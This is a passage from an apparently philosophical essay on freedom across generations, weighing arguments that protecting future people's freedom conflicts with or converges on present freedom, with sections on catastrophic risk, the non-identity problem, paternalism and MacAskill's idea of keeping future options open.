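Institutions last, so a government that takes away people's freedom in order to give more of it to their grandchildren may never give it back. The US constitution still constrains the country's politics, and many former colonies still struggle with institutions that colonisers set up. Schmidt observes that promises of a brief dictatorship followed by free communism have not turned out well so far. This is a good argument against giving anyone sweeping powers, but many restrictions are narrower and do end. Britain rationed food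 from 1940 until 1954, nine years after the war ended, and remained a democracy.

Schmidt also argues that freedom and its absence reinforce themselves. Free societies can experiment and learn, while an elite that extracts wealth from everyone else can use it to control politics and extract more. This is plausible for a free press, which helps people defend their other freedoms. But Schmidt's main example of a justified restriction is on emitting carbon dioxide, a freedom that makes later freedom less likely because it uses up the limited carbon budget it depends on. He suggests that cutting emissions might still make living people freer on balance, because cleaner air would prevent some illness and death among them.

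His last reason concerns lock-in, in which a regime or set of values becomes entrenched for a very long time. A dictator with advanced AI might achieve this, though it is less likely if free institutions are strong when the technology arrives. But preventing lock-in may require restricting some people. Germany's constitutional court, for example, can ban political parties that seek to abolish the free democratic order. Such a power may protect later freedom, but it deprives some voters of the party they want, and a government could abuse it by calling its ordinary opponents a threat.

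General Convergence is therefore convincing about institutions such as elections and free speech, but it doesn't show that later people benefit from every liberty we have now.

### Does reducing catastrophic risk make us freer?

Schmidt acknowledges that people might still override near-term concerns to prevent a catastrophe, because so much is at stake. In response, he gives three arguments for Risk Convergence, the claim that most measures against catastrophic risk probably also preserve or increase near-term freedom.

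The first argument has three premises: catastrophes destroy freedom as well as lives, they could well happen soon, and there are cost-effective ways to make them less likely. The covid pandemic illustrates the first premise, since it led to lockdowns and poverty and cut many lives short. For the second, Schmidt cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, which is a judgment, not a measured frequency. For the third, he cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that reducing catastrophic risk passes American cost-benefit tests even if we count only near-term benefits.

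The asteroid deflection system that Greaves and colleagues discuss shows how this can work. With eight billion people alive, the system would save an expected 4,000 lives for $20 billion, or $5 million per life. American agencies often value a life at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, so the system looks worth buying even if only living people are counted. It would also restrict hardly anybody except the taxpayers who paid for it.

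However, the argument covers only measures that benefit living people overall. Suppose a first measure takes away 1 per cent of our freedom and lowers the chance of extinction in our lifetimes by 3 percentage points, so we gain overall. A second takes away another 1 per cent and lowers that chance by only 0.01 points, so we lose overall. But with 10¹⁴ future people, the second measure would protect the freedom of an expected 10 billion of them while taking away the equivalent of 80 million living people's freedom. Perhaps most current proposals resemble the first measure. Once governments had adopted them all, only measures like the second would remain, and the Swamping Objection would apply again.

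Schmidt's second argument draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who imagines that humanity has lost the power to have children. Writing novels, doing basic research and building good institutions would then lose much of their point. Schmidt infers that a lower risk of extinction makes these options more valuable, and that people with more valuable options are freer. The argument seems right if extinction is certain, but lowering a yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent would hardly change the value of writing a novel. Schmidt accepts that the argument stops working when the risk is already very low. The argument also depends on measuring freedom by the quality of options as well as their number.

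His third argument draws on Maria Paola Ferretti's view that imposing a risk on someone reduces their freedom even if nothing bad happens. If your partner has resolved to play Russian roulette on you while you sleep at some point this year, you are already less free, because you may not live to use your options. By the same reasoning, people who face less catastrophic risk are freer, other things being equal, but a policy that lowers the risk may also restrict them. The second measure makes us only 0.01 percentage points more likely to be able to use our options, which doesn't make up for a 1 per cent loss.

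### Making people free or making free people

The sums behind the Swamping Objection depend on the assumption that we have a reason to create additional free people as well as to make people free. Schmidt accepts that promoting freedom gives us a reason to create them, but not that respecting freedom does. He thinks respect gives us a reason not to create people who would have very little freedom, but no reason to create people who would have a lot.

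Three possible futures, with invented freedom scores, illustrate what depends on this. In all three, the eight billion people alive today live out their lives with a score of 40 each. In the first, the small future, 10 billion more people follow, with 60 each. In the second, the large future, 40 billion follow, with 30 each. In the third, people stop having children, so nobody follows.

| How we compare them | Ranking |
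|---|---|
| Total freedom | Large, small, no more people |
| Average freedom | Small (about 51), no more people (40), large (about 32) |
| Wide person-affecting view | Small beats large, and without a reason to create people neither beats having no more people |

Someone who judges futures by average freedom prefers extinction to the large future, because later people would lower the average. Someone with a wide person-affecting view compares how people in corresponding positions would fare, even if different individuals would fill those positions. She wants any later people to be freer but may be indifferent to whether they exist.

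Schmidt points out that people with any of these views will want to steer humanity away from tyranny if humanity survives. They disagree much more about extinction. So someone who rejects the duty to create free people avoids the most extreme form of swamping, but she can still face swamping whenever a restriction would make billions of later people freer.

Adding up freedom also leads to a version of philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion: a huge population with hardly any freedom can rank above a smaller one with a great deal. Giving more weight to people with little freedom makes this worse. In a plain sum, 10 billion people with 100 units of freedom each tie with a trillion people with 1 unit each. If we instead add up the square roots of each person's freedom, the same 10 billion people tie with only 100 billion people with 1 unit each.

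Schmidt discusses one fix, a "critical range". It works like the minimum level suggested for caged hens, except that adding people whose freedom falls within the range makes the outcome neither better nor worse. He notes that the bottom of the range should be well above zero, because most measures of freedom never go below zero, even for a slave.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

Our policies also affect who will exist. They change when people meet and when they conceive children, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have been born under a different policy. A woman born in 2150 may have few options because we burned too much coal, but she can't complain that we made her less free, since she would never have been born if we had burned less. Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem.

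This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to promote freedom, because she can prefer the freer future without identifying a victim. But it is a problem for Schmidt's duties of respect, which he says we owe to persons. He suggests that we may owe them to types of person, or to whoever turns out to live at a certain time. Similarly, a landlord who neglects the wiring wrongs next year's tenant, whoever that is. This example shows that we can wrong someone without knowing who she is. But the tenant would have existed anyway, so it doesn't show that we can wrong someone by a policy she owes her life to.

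The problem is smaller if everyone is entitled to a minimum amount of freedom, because someone who has less can then complain without claiming that she would otherwise have had more. People just above the minimum can't complain this way, even if we could easily have left people in their position twice as free. Schmidt wants to protect them too, so he still needs duties to types of person.

Whether people can have rights before they exist is also disputed. Floris (2026) argues that distant future people already have a moral status as "expected persons", which gives them some rights now, though less stringent ones than living people have. He thinks respecting those rights should still be a key moral priority. Giving future people weaker rights does only a limited amount to stop their claims from swamping ours. If claims add up and there are 10¹⁴ people to come, each of their claims would have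 to count for less than 1/12,500 of one of ours before ours outweighed theirs.

### Shaping what future people want

Parents, schools and governments already influence what children come to want, and future ones may be able to do so much more thoroughly. Planners could raise a whole population to want only plain food, a warm room and a daily game of cards, and then provide all three. In a survey, nearly everyone would say they were content. A measure of options would show that something was missing only if the planners had also closed off everything else, as in the case of the woman barred from university.

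If they left every other option open, confident that nobody would take one, counting options would reveal nothing wrong. A defender of counting might reply that a person who can't even consider becoming a doctor isn't able to become one, but to apply this, a researcher has to study people's minds as well as their options. Foster's test depends on what someone might reasonably prefer, so the researcher must similarly decide which preferences to consider. Three options are plenty if we consider only preferences that this population could develop, but if we consider what human beings in general might want, these people lack nearly everything.

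A measure of options can also miss suffering that comes from wanting too much. Everyone might be raised to crave fame, which only one person in a million can have. They would have as many options as people who never cared about fame, but they could be miserable all their lives.

We can't avoid influencing what future people want, because nobody can raise a child without influencing what she wants. Feinberg defended a child's "right to an open future", under which adults preserve certain choices until she is old enough to make them. A society could treat later generations similarly, by teaching children to question what it has taught them. This fits Raz's condition of independence, but it wouldn't change a list of the options those children have.

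### Paternalism and sovereignty

Schmidt thinks his view partly captures two related ideas. Andreas Bengtson defends a duty not to treat future generations paternalistically, though other reasons can outweigh it. Axel Gosseries and Jonathan Hoffmann argue that we should respect future generations' "sovereignty". If we leave future people more freedom, we are less likely to violate either duty.

A government can be paternalistic towards people who have not yet chosen anything. Suppose it destroys the formula for the sprinter's drug so that no later athlete can ruin her joints with it. It is acting for the athletes' own good, and it has decided for them. A soft paternalist would check whether their choices were informed and voluntary, but the government can't do this because the athletes haven't made any choices yet. A milder policy would be to keep the formula and attach a warning, like the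 labels Mill wanted on poisons. Someone who gives priority to preventing agony may still think the government was right to destroy the formula.

Sovereignty can conflict with individual freedom. Some constitutions contain "eternity clauses", which no later parliament may amend. Germany's protects human dignity. Such a clause may keep individuals freer for centuries, and it is the kind of lasting institution that General Convergence relies on. But it also takes a decision away from later generations, and counting each person's options doesn't capture this loss of collective autonomy. A rule that let people change the clause only by two large majorities ten years apart would protect individuals nearly as well and leave the final decision to those who live under it.

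### Keeping options open

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that we should not commit to a particular vision of the ideal future, because we have almost no idea what the best one would be like. He wants us to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that is. He thinks such a society would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, let many moral views flourish, keep many futures open and make its major decisions reflectively.

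He gives an example of why survival isn't enough. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, the future will be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. He acknowledges that improving the future may be harder than preventing a catastrophe.

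His proposals for keeping options open include preventing autocracy after AI reaches human-level general abilities, governing space, making commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Most of these would restrict somebody now. Slowing AI development would limit what companies may build and might delay cures that living patients need. Making commitments temporary would restrict people much less, because they could still agree on rules as long as the rules expire unless renewed.

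One objection to keeping options open is that some of the options are bad. A generation that is free to do anything can introduce slavery or breed new kinds of animals that live in agony. MacAskill has particular reason to worry about this, because he and Moorhouse think a near-best future is a narrow target that people are unlikely to reach by default. If so, leaving the best future available does little good unless people are likely to choose it. He therefore proposes steering the future as well as keeping options open, for instance by giving AI systems good values.

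Someone who cares only about human freedom can still justify preventing slavery and permanent tyranny, because both destroy people's later choices, but has no similar reason to prevent farms full of suffering animals.

Someone who also cares about suffering can compare the expected harm of leaving an option open with the expected harm of closing it. Suppose we believe an option would do 1,000 points of harm, and later people have a 1 per cent chance of taking it. If we are wrong about the option, closing it does them 100 points of harm. If we are 95 per cent sure we are right, closing it prevents an expected 0.95 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.5 points of harm and does an expected 0.05 × 100 = 5, so we should close it. If we are only 80 per cent sure, closing it prevents 8 points and does 20, so we should leave it open. We can be much surer that torture is bad than that a particular religion or form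 of government is, which supports closing off the worst kinds of suffering and leaving most other questions to later people.

Closing an option permanently would require lasting control over what later people do, and whoever had that control could also use it to lock in a mistake. It is safer to make terrible options harder to choose, for example through a treaty that a government can leave only after several years' notice.
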